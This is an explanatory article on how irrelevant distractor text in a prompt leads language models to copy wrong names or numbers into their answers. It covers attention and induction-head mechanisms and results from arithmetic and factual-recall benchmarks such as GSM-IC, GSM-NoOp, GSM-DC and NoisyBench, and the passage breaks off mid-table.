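# Irrelevant distractor text copied into language model answers

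## What does it mean for a language model to copy irrelevant text into its answer?

A large language model generates its answer one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the whole prompt, including any text irrelevant to the question. Such irrelevant text is called a distractor. A model copies a distractor when words, names or numbers from it appear in the answer where they do not belong. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Intrusion Pathway* that a question usually reaches a model along with retrieved passages, search results and parts of earlier conversation, only some of which are helpful.

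Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, use an example short enough to keep in mind throughout:

> The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is

The correct continuation is "Beijing". The sentence about Japan is true but does not help with China, and it names a city shortly before the model has to name one. This makes "Tokyo" a more likely continuation. The model may still answer "Beijing", in which case accuracy scores do not measure the increased probability of "Tokyo".

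Arithmetic gives a richer set of errors. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a benchmark called GSM-IC (grade-school math with irrelevant context) by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school word problems. One of the worked examples that they placed in prompts runs, in slightly different words, as follows:

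> Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than that. Liz has 4 peaches. How many apples do Elsa and Anna have between them?

Anna has 7 apples, so the correct answer is 5 + 7 = 12. If a model answers 4, it has given the number of Liz's peaches. If it answers 16, it has added the peaches to the apples (5 + 7 + 4). An answer of 13 has no visible connection with Liz's peaches and looks like a slip in adding 5 and 7. A benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't distinguish between these wrong answers, although only 4 and 16 look like copying.

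This sorting is only approximate. An answer of 9 might come from 5 + 4, with Liz's peaches counted in place of Anna's apples, or from 7 + 2, with no peaches counted. The distractor might also have caused an answer of 13, since an extra sentence could disrupt the addition even if the model doesn't use the number in it. To find out whether the distractor caused an error, one has to give the model the same problem without Liz and see whether the error disappears.

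### How a prompt becomes the next word

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model generates text for readers without a technical background. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of the Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model produces one token per run, adds it to the text and runs again.

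For the capital of China, one run determines the first token of the answer. The apple problem takes many runs if the model writes out its working. Suppose it has written "Elsa and Anna have 5 + 7". If the next token is an equals sign, the answer will probably be 12. If the next token is another plus sign, the model may then copy "4" from the distractor and correctly add the three numbers to get 16, which is the wrong answer. The token that leads to the error can therefore be one, like the plus sign, that doesn't come from the distractor. The capital prompt avoids this complication, so it is much easier to study inside a model.

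Each time it runs, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Therefore, if the logit of "Tokyo" rises, the probability of "Beijing" falls, even if the logit of "Beijing" stays the same. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. Zheng and Shi measure the logit of the correct answer token minus the logit of the distractor token, and call this difference the margin.

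A language model turns a prompt into logits through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the older model GPT-2 XL. At each token's position, the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as the sum of the token's own vector and everything the layers have added so far. The logits come from the finished vector at the last position. Because that vector is a sum, a researcher can take what one component added and measure how far it points towards "Tokyo" or towards "Beijing". This is a useful clue, but as Kukreja and colleagues note, it measures only alignment, and researchers must intervene on the component to learn its effect.

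Each layer adds to the residual stream through a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) infer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that any critical information passing between positions must go through attention. The word "Tokyo" can therefore affect the prediction after the final "is" only if attention heads carry information forward from it, directly or through the words in between. This is a good reason to look for the source of copying among the heads.

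Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head performs two separable operations. It first assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, which determine how much it reads from each. It then writes a transformed version of what it read into the residual stream at the current position. In a copying head, reading a token leads the head to write something that raises that same token's logit. Copying is ordinary behaviour, and Elhage and colleagues found a significant amount of it in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer toy model. Names and technical terms tend to recur in real text, so a model that could not repeat them would predict badly.

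The weights of an attention head always add up to one, so any attention given to a distractor leaves less for the relevant text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head attends only to the words about China and contributes 2 logits to "Beijing". If the sentence about Japan is then put in front and receives 40% of the head's attention, and nothing else changes, the contribution from the words about China drops to 1.2 logits, even though the head has written nothing against "Beijing".

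*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traces the support for a factual answer to several contributions that add together. Some come from heads that respond to the subject of the sentence and some from heads that respond to the relation ("China" and "capital" in the running example). These heads can also extract attributes that are irrelevant to the question. On this account, the total support for a right answer can fall because any one of the contributions has shrunk.

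### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, then when A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to be predicted next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". Many surnames could follow, but the earlier mention makes "Jordan" the best guess.

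The mechanism needs at least two layers, because at the outset the position of B and the position of the second A have no information in common. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues took apart, it works like this:

1. A head in the first layer reads the token just before its own position. At the position of B it reads A, and it writes into the residual stream there a record that the preceding token was A.
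2. When the text reaches the second A, the induction head, in the second layer, searches the earlier positions for one whose record matches A. The position of B matches.
3. The induction head reads B and writes what it has read into the residual stream at the second A. The logit of B goes up.

If there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect. The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B mean, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed that it works on repeated sequences of random tokens. They studied toy models with attention and no multilayer perceptrons. Larger models also form many induction heads, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the mechanism becomes more complex in those models.

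In the capitals example, the prompt ends with the token "is", which also appeared earlier, followed by "Tokyo". An induction head that matched on "is" alone would promote "Tokyo", and a more elaborate head could also match the repeated words "The capital of". Because the distractor supplies such a clear cue for induction, the prompt is effective at causing copying, but it cannot show whether copying needs such a cue. Kukreja and colleagues call copying without one "parroting". *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the broader term "contextual entrainment" for the rise in a token's logit or probability caused by its earlier appearance in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant.

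### Two routes to the wrong answer

This example uses invented numbers to show how a distractor can become the model's answer. Suppose that with no distractor in the prompt, "Beijing" has a logit of 10 and "Tokyo" has a logit of 6, a margin of 4. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "Tokyo" at a margin of m is 1 / (1 + e^m), or about 2% here.

| Invented case | Logit of "Beijing" | Logit of "Tokyo" | Margin | Chance of "Tokyo" |
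|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2% |
| Copying adds 3 to "Tokyo" | 10 | 9 | 1 | 27% |
| "Beijing" loses 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Both | 8.5 | 9 | −0.5 | 62% |

Copying alone raises the probability of "Tokyo" from 2% to 27%. A model that always picks its top-scoring token would still output "Beijing", while one that samples tokens according to their probabilities would output "Tokyo" about one time in four. The loss of support for "Beijing" has an even smaller effect on its own, but the two changes together make "Tokyo" the most probable answer.

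Irrelevant text can therefore cause a wrong answer in two distinct ways, by promoting the distractor and by reducing support for the right answer. In the example, copying accounts for 3 of the 4.5 logits by which the margin falls. Removing only the copying would leave "Tokyo" at 8%, four times its original chance. With other numbers, the loss of support could account for the entire fall.

The margin alone doesn't show which route a failure took. Zheng and Shi measured how far it fell when they put a true but irrelevant fact in front of a question, in prompts covering 19 kinds of relation. The average fall was 3.86 logits, nearly enough to wipe out the lead in the invented example. This average covers only the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts in which the model had favoured the right answer beforehand and the margin fell by at least half a logit, so it describes only distractors that did harm.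 It also combines any gain by the distractor token with any loss by the correct token.

Kukreja and colleagues track the correct token by itself, which is useful because a distractor can lower its logit without proposing a rival answer. For the query "The capital of Germany is", putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. But "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer is expected, which an unrelated sentence doesn't do. The sentence about Tokyo has the same form, so it may well raise the logits of both "Beijing" and "Tokyo", and do harm only to the extent that it raises "Tokyo" more.

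### Three ways to intervene

These measurements show what changes when a distractor is present. Researchers look for the cause of the change by altering the model's internal values during a run and measuring the effect on the margin. Three methods for doing this recur in the literature.

Switching a head off means setting its output to zero, which also removes anything the head writes in support of the right answer. It can make the head look less important than it is, because other heads sometimes compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which other heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If the same happened with a head that had added 3 logits to "Tokyo", switching it off would lower "Tokyo" by only 0.9 logits.

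Blocking attention is narrower because it leaves the heads in place and only stops chosen heads from reading chosen positions, here the words of the distractor. Geva and colleagues do this by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before softmax turns them into weights. The weights must still add up to one, so the attention that the head would have given to the distractor goes to the remaining positions. If one blocks the sentence about Japan, which had taken 40% of a head's attention, and nothing else changes, that head's contribution from the words about China rises from 1.2 logits back to 2. Blocking can thus work against both routes at once. But if another head has already copied "Tokyo" to a position that remains unblocked, the information can still reach the answer from there.

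Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run. For example, one can run "The capital of China is" by itself, save the output of a head at the final "is", and insert it into a run that includes the sentence about Japan. If the margin recovers, the change in that value was enough to account for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the opposite experiment, which puts a value from the distracted run into the clean one, instead tests whether the clean value was necessary. Both experiments require a copy of the prompt without the distractor, so the method is useful for diagnosis but not for fixing the problem in ordinary use, where anyone who had such a copy would just give it to the model.

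All three methods require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Zheng and Shi ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Kukreja and colleagues used four models of about that size and the smaller, older GPT-2 XL. Most of what researchers know about the heads involved in copying comes from models like these, and whether it holds for much larger models is an open question.

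### Changing a circuit and masking its effect

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. The first-layer head and the induction head form one. When a model stops giving the distractor as its answer, for example because of a new instruction or further training, the circuit behind the copying may have changed, so that its heads no longer read "Tokyo" or no longer write it. Alternatively, the circuit may be working just as before while something else outweighs it, in which case the fix has only masked the circuit's effect.

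In the worst case in the table of invented numbers, "Tokyo" has a 62% chance. Removing the copying altogether raises the margin to 2.5 and lowers the chance of "Tokyo" to 8%. Adding 4 logits to "Beijing" from some other source instead raises the margin to 3.5 and lowers the chance of "Tokyo" to 3%. The second fix gives better answers, even though the model still copies exactly as much as it did before.

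In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noticed that a single attention head which promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". They wondered whether such faults persist in larger models, partly "masked by other effects". Masked faults can't be identified from the answers alone, so researchers have to examine what the heads write or intervene on them. Even then, known heads may not account for all the copying, because the circuits that researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

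The distinction matters when the prompt changes. Suppose a different distractor, perhaps one that repeats the wrong city several times, raises the copying write from 3 logits to 7. The model that no longer copies is unaffected, but in the model with the extra 4 logits for "Beijing", the margin returns to −0.5 and "Tokyo" is again the more likely answer.

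## How much accuracy do models lose when an irrelevant sentence or name is added?

Researchers began measuring the harm done by irrelevant text before large language models came into wide use. In 2017, Jia and Liang inserted distracting sentences into reading comprehension passages, and question-answering systems did much worse. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze put misleading words in front of factual statements that language models had to complete, which also caused errors. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

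### GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues took the problems for GSM-IC from GSM8K, a standard collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Each takes two to seven steps, and 60 of them take only two. They then put one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 13 tickets in total. The added sentence might say how many kilometers Jeanne's neighbor rides to the bus station. The sentences come from templates that vary in three ways:

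- The topic is either close to that of the problem or unrelated to it, such as somebody's shoe size.
- The person is either tied to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's father") or someone new ("Ada").
- The number is either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range, such as 5,000.

The combinations give 58,052 variants. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers. To limit costs, they tested models on a random sample of 4,000 variants, about 40 for each original problem.

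They scored the results in two ways. Micro accuracy is the share of all variants that the model gets right, and macro accuracy is the share of the 100 original problems for which it gets every variant right. A model that solves 39 of 40 variants of Jeanne's problem gets credit for 39 correct answers in micro accuracy but no credit for the problem in macro accuracy.

The main tests used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, with four kinds of prompt. A chain-of-thought prompt includes a worked example. A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt has no example, only an instruction to think step by step. With a least-to-most prompt, the model first splits the problem into smaller questions, and with a program prompt, it writes a short Python program.

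| Prompt | No distractor | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that at most 18% of the problems first solved by the baseline prompts were still solved under every distractor. (Strictly, 18 of the 94 problems that least-to-most prompting had solved is 19%.)

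Macro accuracy is a strict measure. A model that got each variant right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 variants of a problem right only 13% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting got 72.4% of variants right, and it got every variant right on six problems. With independent errors, it would have done so on almost none, so some problems must be much easier to disrupt than others.

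When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each variant, at least one was right for 99.7% of the variants. Taking the most common of the 20 answers raised micro accuracy to 88.1% with chain of thought and 93.4% with least-to-most prompting. Micro accuracy also rose, by smaller amounts, when the prompt included a solved example with a distractor or a statement that the model could ignore irrelevant information.

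Some of the drop in accuracy may come from how the problems were chosen rather than from the irrelevance of the added text. Shi and colleagues picked problems that their methods had already solved, so chain-of-thought prompting scored 95% on them, compared with 60.3% on the wider GSM8K development set. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and any change to the text could have made them wrong. Adding a neutral sentence without a number would have shown how many were lucky, but GSM-IC has no such control.

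### Names, topics and numbers

The three features of the distractor affected accuracy by different amounts. The table gives micro accuracy for each, including results for text-davinci-003, a related model that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.

| Model and prompt | Topic: related / unrelated | Person: tied to a character / new | Number: similar / very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 63.1 / 80.7 | 68.3 / 76.6 | 70.2 / 74.6 |
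| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 70.8 / 83.4 | 77.0 / 78.2 | 77.2 / 77.8 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 44.1 / 63.5 | 50.7 / 58.4 | 54.3 / 54.5 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 63.3 / 72.9 | 68.7 / 68.1 | 67.2 / 69.6 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 75.4 / 76.9 | 75.6 / 76.8 | 75.3 / 77.2 |

The topic of the added sentence had the largest effect on accuracy, up to 19 points. The effect of the name in that sentence depended on the model and prompt. With code-davinci-002 and chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 8.3 points lower when the sentence used "Jeanne's father" than when it used a new name. The gap was only 1.2 points with least-to-most prompting, and it disappeared for text-davinci-003 with chain-of-thought prompting.

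The results are more consistent for macro accuracy, which was lower with names tied to a character than with new names in all five rows. Code-davinci-002 with chain of thought solved 22.2% of problems correctly with every distractor that used a new name, but only 10.3% with every distractor that used a name like "Jeanne's father". For text-davinci-003 with least-to-most prompting, these names reduced macro accuracy to zero on problems of more than two steps.

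There are at least two possible reasons. A sentence about Jeanne's father sounds like part of Jeanne's story, so a solver has more reason to use it. It also repeats the word "Jeanne", which could trigger induction heads. Accuracy scores can't separate these explanations. The size of the number hardly mattered, though 5,000 might seem easier to discard than 8 in a problem about a few tickets. The difference in accuracy between small and large numbers was never more than 4.4 points.

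As in the apple problem, a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model copied the distractor. In another GSM-IC problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much a year's soap costs. The answer is $48. The added sentence says that Maria's neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With this sentence in the problem, code-davinci-002 gave three different wrong answers under three kinds of prompt:

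- Least-to-most prompting led to $960, because the model took the 10 months from the distractor and multiplied by it.
- Chain-of-thought prompting led to $96, which is 8 × 12. The model forgot that a bar lasts two months and used nothing from the distractor.
- The program prompt led to $192, which is 8 × 2 × 12. The model multiplied by the two months where it should have divided, again without using the distractor's number.

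### GSM-NoOp and the dispute over relevance

Some researchers find GSM-IC's distractors too artificial. *DIMSUM* (2025), which studies whether describing a problem's discourse structure helps models solve it, excluded the benchmark because many of the added sentences are unrelated to the story. A sentence about a brother's shoe size, for example, makes the text awkward or even incoherent.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, went the other way and added clauses that seem relevant. They called the resulting dataset GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Their best-known example goes roughly like this:

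> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday Oliver picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are slightly small. How many kiwis does Oliver have?

The small kiwis still count toward the total, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models with and without the extra clauses. A selection of their results:

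| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The paper's widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is the fall in Phi-3-mini's accuracy, in percentage points, from 83.7% on the original GSM8K test. The drop is 62.7 points when measured from the model's accuracy on the same templates without the irrelevant clause.

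Solved examples helped less here than they had on GSM-IC. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. Several models scored about the same as before, although some weaker ones improved a great deal. When the eight examples were other problems whose solutions ignore an irrelevant clause, Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues take all this as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. For instance, they point out that models tend to multiply whenever a problem mentions a discount.

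That conclusion depends on the clauses being irrelevant, which *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) disputes. People normally include a detail because it matters, so when a question mentions that some of the fruit is small, a model that leaves out the small fruit may be making a reasonable guess about what the question means.

The examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues published differ in whether the model's answer is defensible. In one, a customer buys ten $9 loaves and ten $3 muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60. Two models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is a defensible reading of a badly worded question. Another example gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer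 is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is hard to justify under any fair reading of the question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the original dataset, so it can't be used to settle how common each type is. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* therefore used a reconstruction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these clauses to be truly irrelevant. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the 2024 paper. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, it fell by 0 to 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

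This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses account for much of the original drop, but weaker evidence that they account for all of it. With 117 questions and an accuracy of around 95%, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way. The auditors also often disagreed about which clauses were relevant. GPT-5.5 passed 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus, the second auditor, passed 36%, and their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rejected clause said that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which most shoppers would ignore when asked for today's price. A language model acting as auditor may reject the clauses most likely to mislead language models, in which case the filter would remove difficulty along with ambiguity. Still, the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.

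In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues answer critics who had argued that several differences between GSM8K and the templated versions were not statistically significant. The appendix does not discuss the objection about relevance.

### Separating the number from the misleading clause

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, included the control that both earlier benchmarks lacked. They also rebuilt GSM-NoOp. For each template, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses, and a person picked one that was plausible enough to distract but left the solution unchanged. Qu and Gomes then wrote two neutral clauses to go with it, one that uses the same number in a remark that doesn't affect the calculation and one that contains no digits. They matched prompt lengths so that length could not explain any difference.

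The table shows how many percentage points each clause cost three open-weight models when they wrote out their working.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, with the number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Misleading, with the number | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra text alone barely lowered accuracy. An extra number lowered it by a few points even when nothing in the clause suggested using it, so ambiguity can't easily explain that part of the loss. Most of the loss came from what the misleading clause seemed to imply. The ambiguity objection still applies there, because the person choosing the clauses looked for ones that might seem relevant.

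When the models had to answer immediately, without any working, the neutral clause with a number caused 44% to 73% as much accuracy loss as the misleading clause, compared with 13% to 30% when they wrote out their steps. A stray number seems to do relatively more harm when there is no written plan for the calculation. But the models answered poorly this way even without a distractor; Llama-3.3-70B, for example, got only 24.1% right.

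Scores from different versions of GSM-NoOp are not directly comparable. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell 57 points in tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues and 30 points in tests by Qu and Gomes, who used different irrelevant clauses and gave the model no solved examples.

### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add one distractor at a time. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark called GSM-DC in which they could control both the number of distractors and the length of the solution. They generate each problem in three stages:

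1. A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It finds the chain of quantities that leads to the answer.
2. It adds distractor nodes outside this chain. Arrows may lead from the needed quantities to the distractors but never back, so the distractors can't affect the answer.
3. It turns every node into a sentence and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

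In a simple case, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. In the distractor, the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T supermarkets. This sentence has the same form as the relevant ones, so it can be recognized as irrelevant only by working out which quantities the answer depends on.

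The program has the correct chain, so it can check the working as well as the answer. Path accuracy counts a solution as correct if it includes every quantity it needs and no extraneous ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be right. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors. Adding distractors reduced accuracy more on problems with more steps. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

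Yang and colleagues propose that the error rate grows roughly as *m* to the power δ, where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they put δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value does not fit the scores just given. Grok-3-Beta's error rate was 57% with one distractor, so the formula would predict an error rate above 200% with 15. The scores support the upward trend more clearly than they support the formula.

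The low step accuracies also overstate how often the models got the answer wrong. A solution that calculates an unnecessary quantity fails on both path and step accuracy even if its final answer is right, and answer accuracy stayed relatively high throughout. GSM-DC also uses arithmetic modulo 5, in which numbers start again from zero at 5 and 4 × 4 equals 1. This may cause mistakes that are unrelated to distraction.

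Path accuracy is a better measure than answer accuracy of whether a model used the distractor, but a solution can also fail it by leaving out something necessary. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model only on problems without distractors. It made more arithmetic errors on problems with distractors even when it followed the right path, so irrelevant text can apparently cause errors in a calculation that doesn't use it.

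The number of distractors also matters in more ordinary problems. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test based on school mathematics in Bangla, includes 60 problems with one to four irrelevant details added by hand. Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 was strongly robust to these details, and DeepSeek V3 lost more accuracy when there were more than two distractors.

### Whole documents and conversations

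A model in everyday use may have far more than a stray sentence to ignore. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark built from eleven existing datasets. These cover questions answered from retrieved documents, difficult reasoning problems, tests of alignment (such as social bias) and tasks that require tools. Each of the 2,766 examples comes in a clean version and three versions with added text: a random document, an unrelated conversation, or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble material relevant to the question. Lee and colleagues filtered the examples to make sure none of the added text helped.

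| Model | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The headline drop of up to 80% is the last model's fall from 32.4 to 6.3. These averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest of the eleven scores. This model's score on a test of retail customer service fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that one result pulls its average down. The ordinary mean of its eleven scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro with hard negatives, the harmonic mean falls by 38% and the ordinary mean by 29%.

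The random documents are the fairest test of irrelevant text, since a hard negative may look like evidence for a wrong answer. They hurt most models less than hard negatives did, but with a random document in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score still fell from 84.4 to 72.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 87.7 to 81.3 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Its score barely changed on SealQA, a set of questions to be answered from search results.

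In Lee and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, falls from 93.0 to 87.0 with a random document, 85.0 with a random conversation, and 33.7 with hard negatives. In one place, they overstate the effect of random text by citing the fall to 33.7 as evidence that random distractors are enough to undermine alignment.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as document search and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean prompts but worsened them on prompts with distractors. The researchers suggest that an agent working in several steps treats the irrelevant text as evidence and then builds on its mistaken conclusions.

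### Where models stand now

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are for models that developers have long since replaced. The newest model in any of these comparisons is Claude Opus 4.6, which was at the frontier in March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. It lost at most about 2 points when one clearly irrelevant clause was added to a grade-school problem. This loss is smaller than the earlier ones because the clauses changed, rather than because of two years of progress, since *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found an equally small loss for the version of GPT-4o that was current when the GSM-NoOp paper came out.

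Open-weight models still lose substantial accuracy. Qu and Gomes tested three in 2026, all released in 2024, and a misleading clause lowered their accuracy by 16 to 30 points. Gemma-2-9B lost the most. It is close in size to the models in which researchers have looked for the attention heads behind copying, so those researchers are studying models that irrelevant text disrupts easily. Whole irrelevant documents or conversations cause larger losses, but the newest models with NoisyBench scores are from 2025, so it is unclear how much of that loss persists in today's best systems.

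## Do the wrong answers contain the distractor's words?

Because accuracy scores don't separate copying from other errors, researchers also track the distractor token itself. They run the model on the question alone, run it again with the distractor in front, and subtract:

> entrainment of a token = its logit with the context − its logit without the context

In the invented example with the two capitals, "Tokyo" has a logit of 6 without the sentence about Japan and 9 with it, so its entrainment is 3. The entrainment is 3 whether the model answers "Beijing" or "Tokyo", so this measure detects the distractor's effect on "Tokyo" even when the model doesn't give that answer.

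Researchers can also subtract log-probabilities, and Kukreja and colleagues report both measures. The two can disagree because a log-probability also depends on the logits of rival tokens. A context that raised every token's logit by 3 would not change the prediction, so it helps to know how the correct answer token's logit changed as well.

### One irrelevant word is enough

Niu and colleagues tested for entrainment with questions from the LRE dataset, a collection of more than 10,000 facts sorted into 47 relations, such as a country and its capital. They kept 15 relations and dropped the ones that were too obscure for the models, such as superheroes and their archenemies. One of their questions is "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", to which the correct answer is "orange". They put four kinds of context in front of such questions:

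- A related context is a true fact of the same kind, such as "On the inside, bananas are white."
- An irrelevant context is a true fact of a different kind, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- A random context is a single token drawn from a general collection of English texts, such as "Promotion".
- A counterfactual context is a false statement of the same kind, such as "On the inside, bananas are green."

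The five models were GPT-2 XL, two Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. In all five, the distractor token gained with every kind of context. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B without and with the context.

| Context | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct token's logit | Correct token's probability |
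|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.9 → 13.0 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.7 → 17.5 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.1 → 8.0 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.7 → 15.5 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.2 → 7.2 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.7 → 15.5 | 38% → 34% |

Irrelevant and random contexts raised the distractor's logit and lowered the correct token's, so they weren't just raising all the logits. Across the five models, these contexts made the distractor roughly 10 to 100 times as probable as before. Related contexts made it only about 4 to 7 times as probable, but its initial probability was higher because "white" is already a plausible color for a fruit.

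The random words suggest that copying does not need the repeated cue that induction relies on, a question the capitals example left open. A prompt that starts with "Promotion" and then asks about mangoes has no such cue, yet "Promotion" still becomes more likely.

Meaning still affects the size of the effect. Niu and colleagues found that false statements caused more entrainment than true ones. For example, they placed either "Japan is in Africa" or "Japan is in Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is in. False statements like the first raised the logit of the continent they named more than true statements did.

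### A common effect that rarely decides the answer

The distractor tokens usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a hundredfold increase raises them only to between 0.001 and 0.1. If a model samples its answers, the average probability of the distractor token is the expected share of answers that begin with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 1 answer in 400 after an irrelevant fact, 1 in 280 after a random word and 1 in 33 after a related fact. The averages don't show how often a model that always picks its top token would copy the distractor.

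A distractor token can rise far in the ranking without becoming the answer. In Niu and colleagues' test prompts about country capitals, adding a related fact as context moved the distractor's average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757 to 37.5. This entrainment was strong, but the correct token's average rank was 1.00 with and without the context, so a model picking its top token would still have named the right capital.

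Capitals are easy for Llama-3.1-8B, however, and copying is a greater danger where the model is less sure of the answer. These are its averages for four of the relations, without a related fact and then with one:

| Relation | Correct token's probability | Distractor's probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 83% → 91% | 0.01% → 0.1% | 10.9 → 8.1 |
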